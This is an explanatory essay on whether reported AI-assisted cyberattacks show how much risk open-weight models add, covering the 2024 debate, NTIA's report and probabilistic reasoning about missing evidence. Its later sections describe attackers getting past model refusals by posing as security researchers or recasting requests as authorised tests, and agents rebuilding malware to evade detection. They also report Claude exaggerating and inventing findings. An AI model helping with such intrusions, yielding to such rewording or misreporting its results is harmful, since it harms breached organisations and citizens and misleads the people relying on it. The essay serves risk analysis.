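# AI-assisted attacks as evidence about the marginal risk of open-weight models

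## The 2024 claim that evidence was missing, and the objection to it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. In early 2024 the best-known open-weight models were Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, runs on computers that its developer controls, and people use it through a chat page or an interface for other software (an API). Researchers, companies and governments have disagreed for years about how much harm the open release of weights makes possible. Part of that disagreement is about whether past AI-assisted attacks by criminals and state hackers are evidence about open-weight models in particular.

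Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, trace the argument back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the release. The argument intensified in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, whose users easily got round its filters against explicit images, and again in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after Meta had offered them to researchers under a non-commercial licence.

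These episodes show what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Safeguards against misuse include refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and account bans. Most of these are part of the developer's service, so a downloaded copy of the weights lacks them. A user with some skill can also remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. The developer cannot see what happens on someone else's machine or take the copy back. Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts, which is called jailbreaking, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which can also weaken the refusals.

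The question for policy is how much harm a model adds beyond what would happen without it, which is usually called its marginal risk. "Marginal" is used here in the economist's sense of "additional", so a marginal risk can be enormous. Measuring it requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer a lot. Suppose scammers in a certain country succeed 100 times a month with no AI, 130 times if only closed models exist, 125 times if only open-weight models exist, and 135 times if both exist. Open-weight models then add 5 successful scams a month against a baseline of closed models, but 25 against a baseline of no AI. The results differ because of substitution, which means that attackers switch to another tool when the first is unavailable. In 2024, hardly anyone had real figures for this kind of comparison.

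### The framework and the survey

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper on 27 February 2024, deliberately soon after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had asked the public more than 50 questions about open-weight models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the NTIA to report on the models' benefits and risks. The paper's 25 authors came from 16 organisations. Some worked at companies that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

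They proposed six steps for anyone who wants to assess the risk of a given kind of misuse, and adapted them from threat modelling, the standard way in which computer-security specialists reason about attackers:

1. Name the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models. Phishing, for example, is old.
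3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing certain material.
4. Give evidence of what open-weight models add, given those risks and defences, in comparison with closed models or with older technology such as web search.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Step four is the most important. In a blog post of the same date and title, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues illustrated it with a study that MIT researchers released in October 2023. The researchers examined what a malicious user could learn from an open-weight language model about making pandemic-causing pathogens, and concluded that preventing catastrophe required keeping such weights from spreading. They had not compared the model with the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that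 people with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than people with the internet alone.

Kapoor and colleagues listed seven kinds of misuse that other writers had linked to open-weight models. For each, they picked one earlier study that discussed openness and scored it on the six steps. The scores for step four, with the gaps they named, are as follows.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk in the chosen study | What the authors found missing |
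|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | absent | whether open-weight models help emails past existing defences |
| Malware | absent | comparison with closed models or with material on the web |
| Disinformation | absent | demand for the content, its real effect, the cost of spreading it |
| Biological weapons | absent | comparison with the web; evidence on how closed models' safeguards hold up |
| Voice-cloning scams | partial | direct comparison with closed models and other tools |
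| Intimate images made without consent | partial | comparison with closed models and with tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | nothing |

Only the last of these studies was complete on all six steps. The proportion of incomplete studies, six of seven, can't be generalized to the whole literature, because the paper covered one study per topic and some of those studies had not set out to compare open with closed models. The paper also stated that an incomplete score did not mean a study was flawed, only that the study could not establish on its own that open-weight models had added to the risk.

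Overall, they concluded that existing research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of these models. This conclusion is about the research, so the marginal risk could have been near zero, or large but unmeasured. The blog post includes a similar warning that evidence of minimal marginal risk today would not rule out risks later, once the underlying assumptions change.

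The finding could still easily be read as reassurance. A co-author announcing the paper in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* contrasted it with the view that the wide availability of models like Llama 2 is a net negative for society, and hoped for a debate about "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". The paper did assess the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse, judging it already considerable for sexual images made without consent and low for automated vulnerability detection.

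The low verdict rested on three reasons. Vulnerability detection is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and attackers had long had free tools for it, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a kit for testing a system's defences by attacking it. Closed models also did little to stop attackers, because honest programmers ask models to find flaws in code too, and a model developer who wanted to block attackers would have to tell the two groups apart. When Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same vulnerable code, both spotted the flaw. Defenders could also run the same searches and patch what they found.

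All this is reasonable, but the paper also cites a lack of known evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open-weight models. That counts for less, because attackers seldom publish their methods. The paper states that its verdict depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improve.

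### Do real attacks dispute it?

The blog post's closing recommendations included that policymakers assess how proposed regulation would affect open-weight models, "especially in the absence of authoritative evidence of their marginal risk". A reader objected in the comments that the AI-assisted attacks that had already happened seemed to contradict the claim that such evidence was absent. The reader considered it self-evident that closed models were safer. The reader also argued that victims would hardly agree that the risks were low, and that it was naive to judge by the past when AI agents able to work inside computer systems were on the way.

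One co-author replied that there was confusion about the word "marginal". The paper used "marginal risk" to mean risk compared with closed models and other technology like the internet, not low risk. The co-authors agreed that people should assess this risk in advance, and had proposed a framework for that reason. The co-author who replied also granted that open-weight models are hard to monitor or moderate, but said this alone does not show how much harm follows for any particular kind of misuse.

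That reply is right about the word, but it leaves the reader's examples unexamined, and they deserve a look one at a time.

The first was a company that lost $25 million to "a deep fake CFO". In early February 2024, Hong Kong police said an employee of a multinational firm, later identified as the engineering company Arup, had sent roughly that sum to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and other fake colleagues. Public accounts of the case did not establish which software the fraudsters had used. Learning that they had downloaded it for free would not be enough to show that open-weight models added to the risk. As Kapoor and colleagues point out in their history of the debate, face-swapping programs were causing harm before the large general-purpose models existed, so a fraud that used one of those programs would belong to the baseline.

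In the New Hampshire case, the tool was identified. Two days before the state's Democratic primary in January 2024, voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that told them to save their votes for November. According to TechSpot, the 39-second message was made with ElevenLabs, a commercial text-to-speech service that runs on a closed model. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had paid $500 to have them sent. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, imposed a $6 million penalty under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 because the calls also showed a false number, which can be done without AI.

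The reader's remaining example was a pair of reports from 14 February 2024, two weeks before the paper. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes five groups that had used the company's services, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. They looked up public information, translated technical papers, debugged code and wrote scripts. Three of the five also produced text that was likely meant for phishing or could have been used for it. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified and wrote that the activity fitted its earlier finding that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools without AI could already do. Microsoft's companion report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), describes behaviour consistent with attackers using AI as one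 more productivity tool, and notes that neither company had yet seen particularly novel or unique techniques result from it. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but there is no doubt about which model was involved, since the whole account comes from the company that ran it.

One of the reader's examples involved unidentified software, and the others involved closed services. They therefore do not rebut the claim that evidence about open-weight models was missing. The two state-hacking reports even fit the suspicion in the 2024 paper that closed access does not reliably prevent misuse.

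OpenAI's findings do give some support to the reader's other claim, that closed models are safer. OpenAI noticed the groups and shut them out, and another commenter cited the same report as a sign that companies that rent out access can at least discover misuse after the fact. Nobody could have written that report about Llama 2 running on a hacker's own machine. The two sides also disagreed less about the future than the exchange suggested, since the paper included the caveat that current evidence may not hold later.

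### The spear-phishing study

Another reader objected with a better example, spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one person. The paper's survey had listed evidence of marginal risk for spear phishing as absent, even though the study in question seemed to show that language models help attackers do it on a large scale.

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, had built most of such a campaign as a demonstration. He used GPT-4 to write a short program that collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019, and the older GPT-3.5 to turn each page into a biography. GPT-4 would refuse a plain request for a spear-phishing email, so he asked it what makes such emails effective, picked the principles that agreed with the research literature, and put them into a prompt with the target's details. This produced personal messages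 to more than 600 politicians, at a fraction of a cent each with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models. He estimated that generating 1,000 emails with Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, would cost $10 and take less than two hours. By posing as a security researcher, he also got GPT-4 to write a basic macro for Office documents that downloads and runs a malicious file. He had no formal background in cybersecurity, and the main steps took a few hours.

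Nearly all of this involved closed models. Hazell tried one open-weight model, a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, through a public chat site. On what he called a superficial examination, its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's but not as good as GPT-4's, and some of its answers were poor or irrelevant. He did not test whether a message would get past a spam filter or whether a recipient would believe it. Kapoor and colleagues scored the study on the six steps. They judged that it clearly addressed the threat, partly addressed existing risk and ease of defence, and did not address the other three.

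In the comments, a co-author named two gaps in Hazell's evidence. Hazell had not shown that the emails could get past existing defences, such as spam filters and the protections built into operating systems. He had also not shown that open-weight models posed more risk than closed ones, because the text of phishing emails can look so harmless that the developer of a closed model might miss them too.

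The reader conceded that the study did not cover these points but doubted that they would turn out in the 2024 paper's favour. The reader expected emails with more thought behind them to get through at least as well as handmade ones. The 2024 paper made no claim either way about that, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) later tested how often people click on such emails. The reader also saw no way to detect or prevent phishing with an open-weight model once someone had stripped its safeguards, and so thought that any detection or prevention by a closed developer would probably be better.

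A second author then put the case more bluntly. He had first believed that closed models were easier to safeguard, but had changed his mind. He argued that nothing in the text of a phishing email marks it as malicious. The harm is in the link or the attachment, which the model never processes. A model that refused to write personal, persuasive emails would constantly refuse requests from marketers.

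The reader replied that this is true of a model but not of a service. A company that runs a closed model knows who has logged in, sees all of a user's requests, and can compare that user with others. It therefore has some chance of catching a phisher, whereas there is no chance of doing so with an open-weight model.

Both of them have a point, and Hazell had already made both points. He wrote that safeguards inside the model are probably ineffective against phishing, for the reason the second author gave, and that controlled access through an API allows a company to ban users, trace criminal content and screen suspicious requests with additional models. He also warned that powerful open-weight models could undermine this approach, but he did not conclude that governments should act on that warning yet. He wrote that there did not appear to be much evidence that open-weight language models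 could cause significant harm by helping cybercrime at scale, and that policymakers should not rush to regulate them without better understanding the potential for misuse. Hazell's view of the evidence was therefore close to that of Kapoor and colleagues, against whom the reader had cited his study.

The questions left unresolved between the reader and the authors were factual: how often closed services catch people who use them for phishing, and how many of those people then carry on with an open-weight model. OpenAI's report shows that closed services catch some of them. But the five groups in the report were state hackers, and OpenAI found them with the help of information from Microsoft, so the report is weak evidence of how likely a service is to catch an ordinary scammer with a new account. The exchange contains no evidence about how many people carry on with an open-weight model after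 being caught.

### What NTIA concluded

NTIA answered on 30 July 2024 with its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, which drew on 332 public comments and meetings with experts. The report assessed marginal risk by comparing open-weight models with other existing technologies, including closed models and models too small to fall under the executive order, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Under that definition, harm done with a small open-weight model is part of the baseline.

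NTIA was less even-handed about safeguards than the second author in the comments. In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA granted that people get around the safeguards of closed models, but held that developers have ways to counter this which do not work reliably once the weights are public. It cited research in which stripping the safety training from a version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. NTIA was much more cautious about the resulting harm. It wrote that the marginal cybersecurity risk "remains unclear" and probably depends on the kind of attack and the attackers' existing capabilities. If open-weight models gave attackers a meaningful advantage in the near term, it might be in phishing and similar deception.

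Unlike the reader's list, the chapter mentions an attack with an open-weight model. It cites a news report in which the security company CrowdStrike connected Llama 2 with the theft of employees' login details. NTIA seems to have been unsure how to interpret the report. The main text says the model "may have helped" the attackers, while a footnote states that it had already helped them.

NTIA concluded overall that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. Kapoor and colleagues had said something similar in February, and NTIA's conclusion is not fully independent of theirs, since the agency cites their paper in its discussion of cyber risk. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for each risk, and act if a threshold was crossed. It also advised tracking how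 long open-weight models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, because that interval is the time available for making policy. Limits on the release of weights would require significant evidence of risk, but NTIA acknowledged that, unless research and monitoring improved, such evidence might arise only after someone had developed or released the models in question.

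## What a report of an attack can and cannot show about marginal risk

The reader who objected to the 2024 paper pointed to attacks and concluded that the missing evidence already existed. That argument runs three claims together:

1. Attackers use AI.
2. AI raises harm above what it would be with no AI.
3. Open-weight models raise harm above what it would be if every model were closed.

A reliable report of an attack shows that at least one attacker used AI. It also helps show whether AI raises harm, since investigators can often describe what the attacker got the model to do and judge how hard the work would have been by hand. To judge from a report whether open weights raise harm, one has to know what the attacker would have done if nobody had released the weights. An investigator who is trying to get a company's network running again has little reason to find that out.

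People use "marginal risk" for both the risk that AI adds and the risk that open weights add, so the two are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with existing alternatives, "such as closed models or other technologies", which are two different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), use the term more broadly. They first use past frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate how much harm a given kind of attacker, such as a ransomware gang that targets small companies, does without AI. They then estimate how much more harm the same attackers would do if they all made full use of AI. That difference could be huge even if open-weight models contributed nothing to it.

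*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests the clearer names "pre-AI baseline" and "post-AI baseline." The first is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The second includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper also reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Neither baseline quite matches a world with only closed models, since the most dangerous models available may include open-weight ones.

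NTIA set a stricter test than either. Besides comparing the risk with that from closed models and other technology, it required that future open-weight models add risk beyond that from models already released. It did so because restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released. Under this test, an attack that used an already public model is part of the baseline for the next release, so a report of it can only help forecast what a more capable model would add.

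### The arithmetic of substitution

The general formula is simple:

*marginal risk of a release = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* contains a guess that openly releasing models capable of "significantly helping amateurs" to cause mass deaths would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if they were not released. Its author also thinks open-weight models can reduce some larger risks from AI, by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of what AI can do. So the marginal risk could be positive for one kind of harm and negative for another.

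The expected harm with and without a release is usually a guess, so an invented example shows more clearly how the formula works. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks in one year with a newly released open-weight model. If the developer had kept the weights private, 70 of the attackers would have used closed models, whose providers would have stopped 10 of them. Another 15 would have used older tools, and the remaining 15 would have given up.

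| What the attackers would do without the release | Attackers | Attacks that would still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Use a closed model | 70 | 60 |
| Use older tools | 15 | 15 |
| Give up | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The release therefore adds 25 attacks, although attackers used the model in 100. If defenders use the same model to stop 10 other attacks that they would otherwise have missed, the net increase is 15.

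The biggest unknown here is how many attackers the closed providers would stop. With the other figures unchanged and defenders left out, the release adds 15 attacks if the providers stop nobody and 85 if they stop all 70. A count of 100 attacks is compatible with both. In 2024 NTIA described technical understanding of how well different safeguards work as limited, and thought that the protections on closed models might matter a good deal. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that an outsider would struggle to find out, because companies may keep some safeguards confidential for competitive or security reasons and appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work.

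The example also treats every attack as equally harmful. If an attack with older tools does half as much damage, the 15 attacks in that row count as 7.5, and the release adds the equivalent of 32.5 attacks instead of 25. Attackers can also combine models, and Williams and colleagues note that two models with slightly different abilities may do more harm together than either could alone. An attacker might give a closed model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job, and give an open-weight model the parts that the closed one refuses. Such an attack could depend on open weights even though the closed model did most of the work, and a report based on the closed provider's records might omit the open-weight model.

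Substitution matters for defenders too. The 10 attacks that defenders stop count in favour of the release only if they could not have stopped them with a closed model. A developer who keeps the weights private can also give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study, compares releasing a new model to everyone with giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In its calculations, equal gains for both sides led to more intense attacks and left defenders no better off. But the calculations rest on estimates of what the models can do, not on records of attacks. Kapoor and colleagues were more hopeful about defence against automated searches for software flaws, because defenders have better access to the systems and can monitor them automatically.

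Suppose that police seize the laptop of one of the 100 attackers and find the open-weight model on it. If they know nothing else, there is a 25% chance that the attack would not have happened without the release. That figure would rise if they learned that the attacker had lost several accounts with closed services before downloading the model, or had fine-tuned the weights for a task that closed models dependably refuse. A history of switching freely between open-weight and closed models would instead suggest that a closed model would have worked just as well.

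Reports of attacks with closed models are also evidence about substitution. If attackers completed an attack with a closed model, it is more plausible that many of the 70 would have succeeded with one too. Reports of a provider banning attackers early make it more plausible that providers would have stopped some of the 70. Neither kind of report shows what proportion would have been stopped, because nobody knows how many attackers the providers never noticed.

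The sum becomes misleading when several open-weight models are equally useful to attackers. Suppose there are two such models, and every attacker would have used the other if either had stayed private. Each release on its own then adds no attacks, but the two together add 25. *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post that argues against using marginal risk to justify building dangerous AI, says similarly that a laboratory handling dangerous viruses carelessly isn't excused because another laboratory is careless too. One commenter on the post gave an example with three AI developers, any of which might cause a catastrophe, in which removing one lowered the chance of catastrophe only from about 89% to 86%.

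*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against judging each open-weight release only against the previous one, because a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The 2024 dispute was about open-weight models as a class, so the fair comparison is with a world that has none of them.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

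In the 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because of a lack of reported attacks. They knew of advertisements on the dark web for tools that supposedly ran such searches, but it was unclear whether any of them used an open-weight model.

Medical statisticians have faced the same kind of argument. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Their main example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, which had 100 patients although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. Even if one treatment was better by an amount that mattered to patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant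 result. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates as much as 20 percentage points apart.

That trial found no evidence of a difference, but it was too small to show that there was none, because it could easily have missed a difference if one existed. Treating such a result as evidence of no difference can do harm. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five had found a significant effect. Taken together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to appreciate this because most of the individual trials had seemed to show no benefit.

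Altman and Bland were also uneasy about officials and scientists who said there was "no evidence" of a danger to the public. Their examples included a suspected link between cot mattresses and sudden infant deaths, and the possible spread of BSE, or mad cow disease, from cows to people. Seven months after their 1995 article, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. An expert inquiry later found nothing to support the mattress theory. In 1995 the public could not tell from the words "no evidence" which danger was real and which was a false alarm. Altman and Bland advised asking first whether there is any information at all.

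*The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* makes the same complaint about journalism. In early 2020 officials said there was no evidence that COVID was airborne, meaning that nobody had yet done the study. Headlines later said there was no evidence that vaccines had killed 45,000 people, meaning that the claim was false. It suggests writing "no evidence either way" when nobody has investigated. In a discussion of *Zvi’s Law of No Evidence*, one commenter used Bigfoot to illustrate the difference between searching and finding nothing, and never searching at all. Someone replied that even if nobody has searched, the lack of a discovery is some evidence against Bigfoot, because people could have come across it by chance.

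The reply is correct, and probability theory shows how to measure the strength of such evidence. An observation supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the strength of that support is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. So if finding a case would make frequent attacks more likely, finding none must make them less likely, though perhaps only slightly.

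In another invented example, criminals carried out either 20 attacks with open-weight models in a given year or only 2, and you think the two equally likely before looking at any reports. Each attack has a 5% chance of coming to light and being traced to an open-weight model, independently of the others. The probability of finding no case is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if there were 20 attacks, and 0.95², or about 0.90, if there were 2. Finding nothing therefore favours the smaller number by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, and should lower your probability of 20 attacks from 50% to about 28%.

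The table below repeats the calculation for other chances of detection. It also gives the result if investigators find exactly one case.

| Chance of detecting each attack | No case found, if there were 20 attacks | No case found, if there were 2 | Probability of 20 attacks after finding none | Probability of 20 attacks after finding exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 50% | cannot happen |
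| 5% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 28% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.64 | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 0.25 | about 1 in 260,000 | about 1 in 26,000 |

If each attack has a 50% chance of being detected, finding none is almost decisive evidence that there were not many. Finding a single case is also a good reason to think there were few, because 20 attacks would have produced about ten cases. But when detection is poor, a single case is a good reason to suspect many more.

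The calculation assumes that each attack's chance of discovery is independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose there's a 50% chance that investigators never check which model attackers used, and a 50% chance that they check and trace 10% of attacks. The average chance of detection is still 5%. But finding nothing now lowers the probability of 20 attacks only to 38%, because a failure to check would have hidden all of them.

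The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was at the start. With 5% detection, someone who began 90% sure of the higher number should still be 78% sure after finding nothing, and someone who began 10% sure should drop to about 4%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, yet they disagree almost as much as before. This may partly explain why people on the two sides of the open-weight debate changed their views so little in response to the same record.

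In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer argues that a probabilistic approach fits some sciences badly. Geologists who study the distant past often argue from missing traces even when they had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it helps them investigate related assumptions. It seems sensible to treat missing attack reports the same way. The related assumption here is the chance of detection, which depends on how investigators identify models and who has access to the records. The absence of reports can't reveal either of these.

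Even a perfect count of attacks with open-weight models would not show how many would have happened anyway by other means. If a quarter of them would not have happened without the release, as in the earlier example before counting defenders, then the release added 5 attacks if the count is 20, and half an attack on average if the count is 2. If none of the attackers needed open weights, the release added no attacks in either case.

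The 2024 finding of insufficient evidence about marginal risk mostly reflected a lack of research, because most of the surveyed studies had not made the full comparison with closed models and older tools. Much of that comparison is still missing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk compared with closed models as an open uncertainty, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. Even basic testing is patchy. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

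### What "authoritative" could mean

In their blog post, Kapoor and colleagues referred to the absence of "authoritative evidence" of marginal risk without defining "authoritative". The reader who objected seems to have thought that known attacks were authoritative enough. That depends on whether authoritative evidence must identify the model, be independently confirmed, or include a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

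The least demanding requirement is that a report identify the model the attacker used. If nobody knows which model it was, the attack can't count as evidence about open weights in particular. Kapoor and colleagues seem to have wanted more. In explaining their score for the malware study, they noted that it gave no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to real incidents and did not compare them with closed models and the web. An incident traced to an open-weight model would have supplied that evidence but not the comparison.

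Independent confirmation of an attack is much easier to get when the attacker used a closed model. The model's provider may have logs of what the attacker asked and can show them to an outside investigator. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no such logs, so an investigator needs traces from the attacker's or the victim's machines. If "authoritative" meant confirmed from the developer's records, no attack using a privately run open-weight model could qualify. The chance of detection in the table would then be 0%, and the absence of authoritative evidence would carry no information about how many of these attacks there had been.

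If "authoritative evidence" requires a comparison, even a good report of an ordinary attack doesn't qualify, because it can't show what would have happened without the open-weight model. The co-author's reply in the comments about the word "marginal" suggests this reading. The standard is fair for anyone who wants to quantify marginal risk. But under it, "no authoritative evidence" means little more than that nobody has done the study, which isn't evidence either way. It also wouldn't answer an argument from the exchange about spear phishing, where a different reader saw no way to detect or prevent phishing with an open-weight model once its safeguards were gone. That argument gives a reason to expect some added harm, but no estimate of how much. How strong the evidence should be before a government acts is a separate question.

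A single well-documented case could refute the claim that there is no evidence that open weights add to harm. Suppose two closed services ban a scammer, who then downloads an open-weight model and uses it to defraud 50 people. The police recover the model and the full history of the attempts, and the scammer had no other tool that would have worked. This case would be much weaker evidence against the claim that open weights add only a little harm, because one added fraud is compatible with a total of 25 a year or 25,000. How much it should change anyone's estimate would depend on how many similar frauds the police would normally have found.

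*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In absolute terms, a single attack that killed thousands of people, and that the attacker could not have carried out without open weights, would be enough to refute the claim that open-weight models add only a little harm. A few years without such an attack would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. If an attack that kills five million people has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, but there is still a 96% chance that the first two years pass without one.

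## Reported attacks that used closed models

OpenAI's February 2024 report described state hackers who asked a chatbot for help with translation and code. Since then, attackers have begun to delegate whole intrusions to AI agents, and investigators have published much more detailed accounts of what the agents did. In most of the best-documented cases, the attackers used closed models.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

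Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude a cover story and a list of preferred methods. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000.

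There is little doubt about which model the criminal used, because he or she was using Anthropic's service. The damage is less clear, because the report does not state whether any victim paid. The ransom notes and instructions in the report are simulated examples, so readers can't check the originals.

The better-known case came three months later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

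Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to start breaking in and what to steal. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, partly because the requests came faster than any person could have typed them. In one typical stretch, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

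Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for leaving out technical indicators. These are the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders look for the same intruder on their own systems. The report didn't name any victims either. The criticism is fair, because without such details outsiders can't check the link to China, the number of breaches or the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since the report recommends AI, and Claude in particular, for defence.

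Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much harm Claude added. The group was well funded and mostly used freely available security-testing tools. If its hackers would have broken into the same handful of organisations by hand, Claude saved them a lot of labour but added no victims. If they would have had time for only one or two, Claude added several. Anthropic's logs can't show how many organisations the group would have broken into without Claude.

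Anthropic has since published more evidence that others can check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives technical indicators for several cases. In one, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products recognised the attackers' malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting on a Russian group called Midnight Blizzard, and in July 2026 Microsoft had described the campaign's method of stealing data from hotel guests. This outside reporting supports the existence of the campaign, but not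 Claude's part in it.

### Logs that attackers left behind

In other cases the evidence came from the attackers' own files rather than from an AI company. The most detailed example is OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026). A hacker had taken over a server and was launching attacks from it. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the hacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers.

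The directory held more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, including the hacker's instructions and the models' reasoning and refusals. The logs show that the hacker used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for nearly all of the work and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a little of it. Together, the models helped the hacker breach at least 14 companies.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who gave vague orders and left Claude to find weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and collect the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, from which the researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money from it.

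In all those sessions the two models flagged only ten policy violations, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data. He got past most of these flags by rewording the request as part of an authorised security test. Many professionals make the same kind of request honestly, so the researchers opposed stricter refusals.

The Claude installation was also stolen. Its owner, a software developer, had used it for websites and other harmless projects. In the 2024 exchange about phishing, a reader argued that a company running a closed model knows who has logged in and can compare that user with others. That argument is weaker when an attacker uses an honest customer's access.

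A similar case did far more damage to ordinary people. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that one hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to the research firm Gambit Security. The hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to take hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

It would be wrong to conclude that anybody can now do this. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of logs from many attackers, and found that skill still made a large difference. Novices produced malicious tools that worked after a fashion but that they could barely repair or improve. Experts built very effective ones. The safeguards did little to stop either group. In one case a model began to object only after it had already supplied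 a working tool for knocking websites offline. (The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, doesn't belong with these cases, because OpenAI's own models caused it during testing.)

### Gemini, and an exploit from an unknown model

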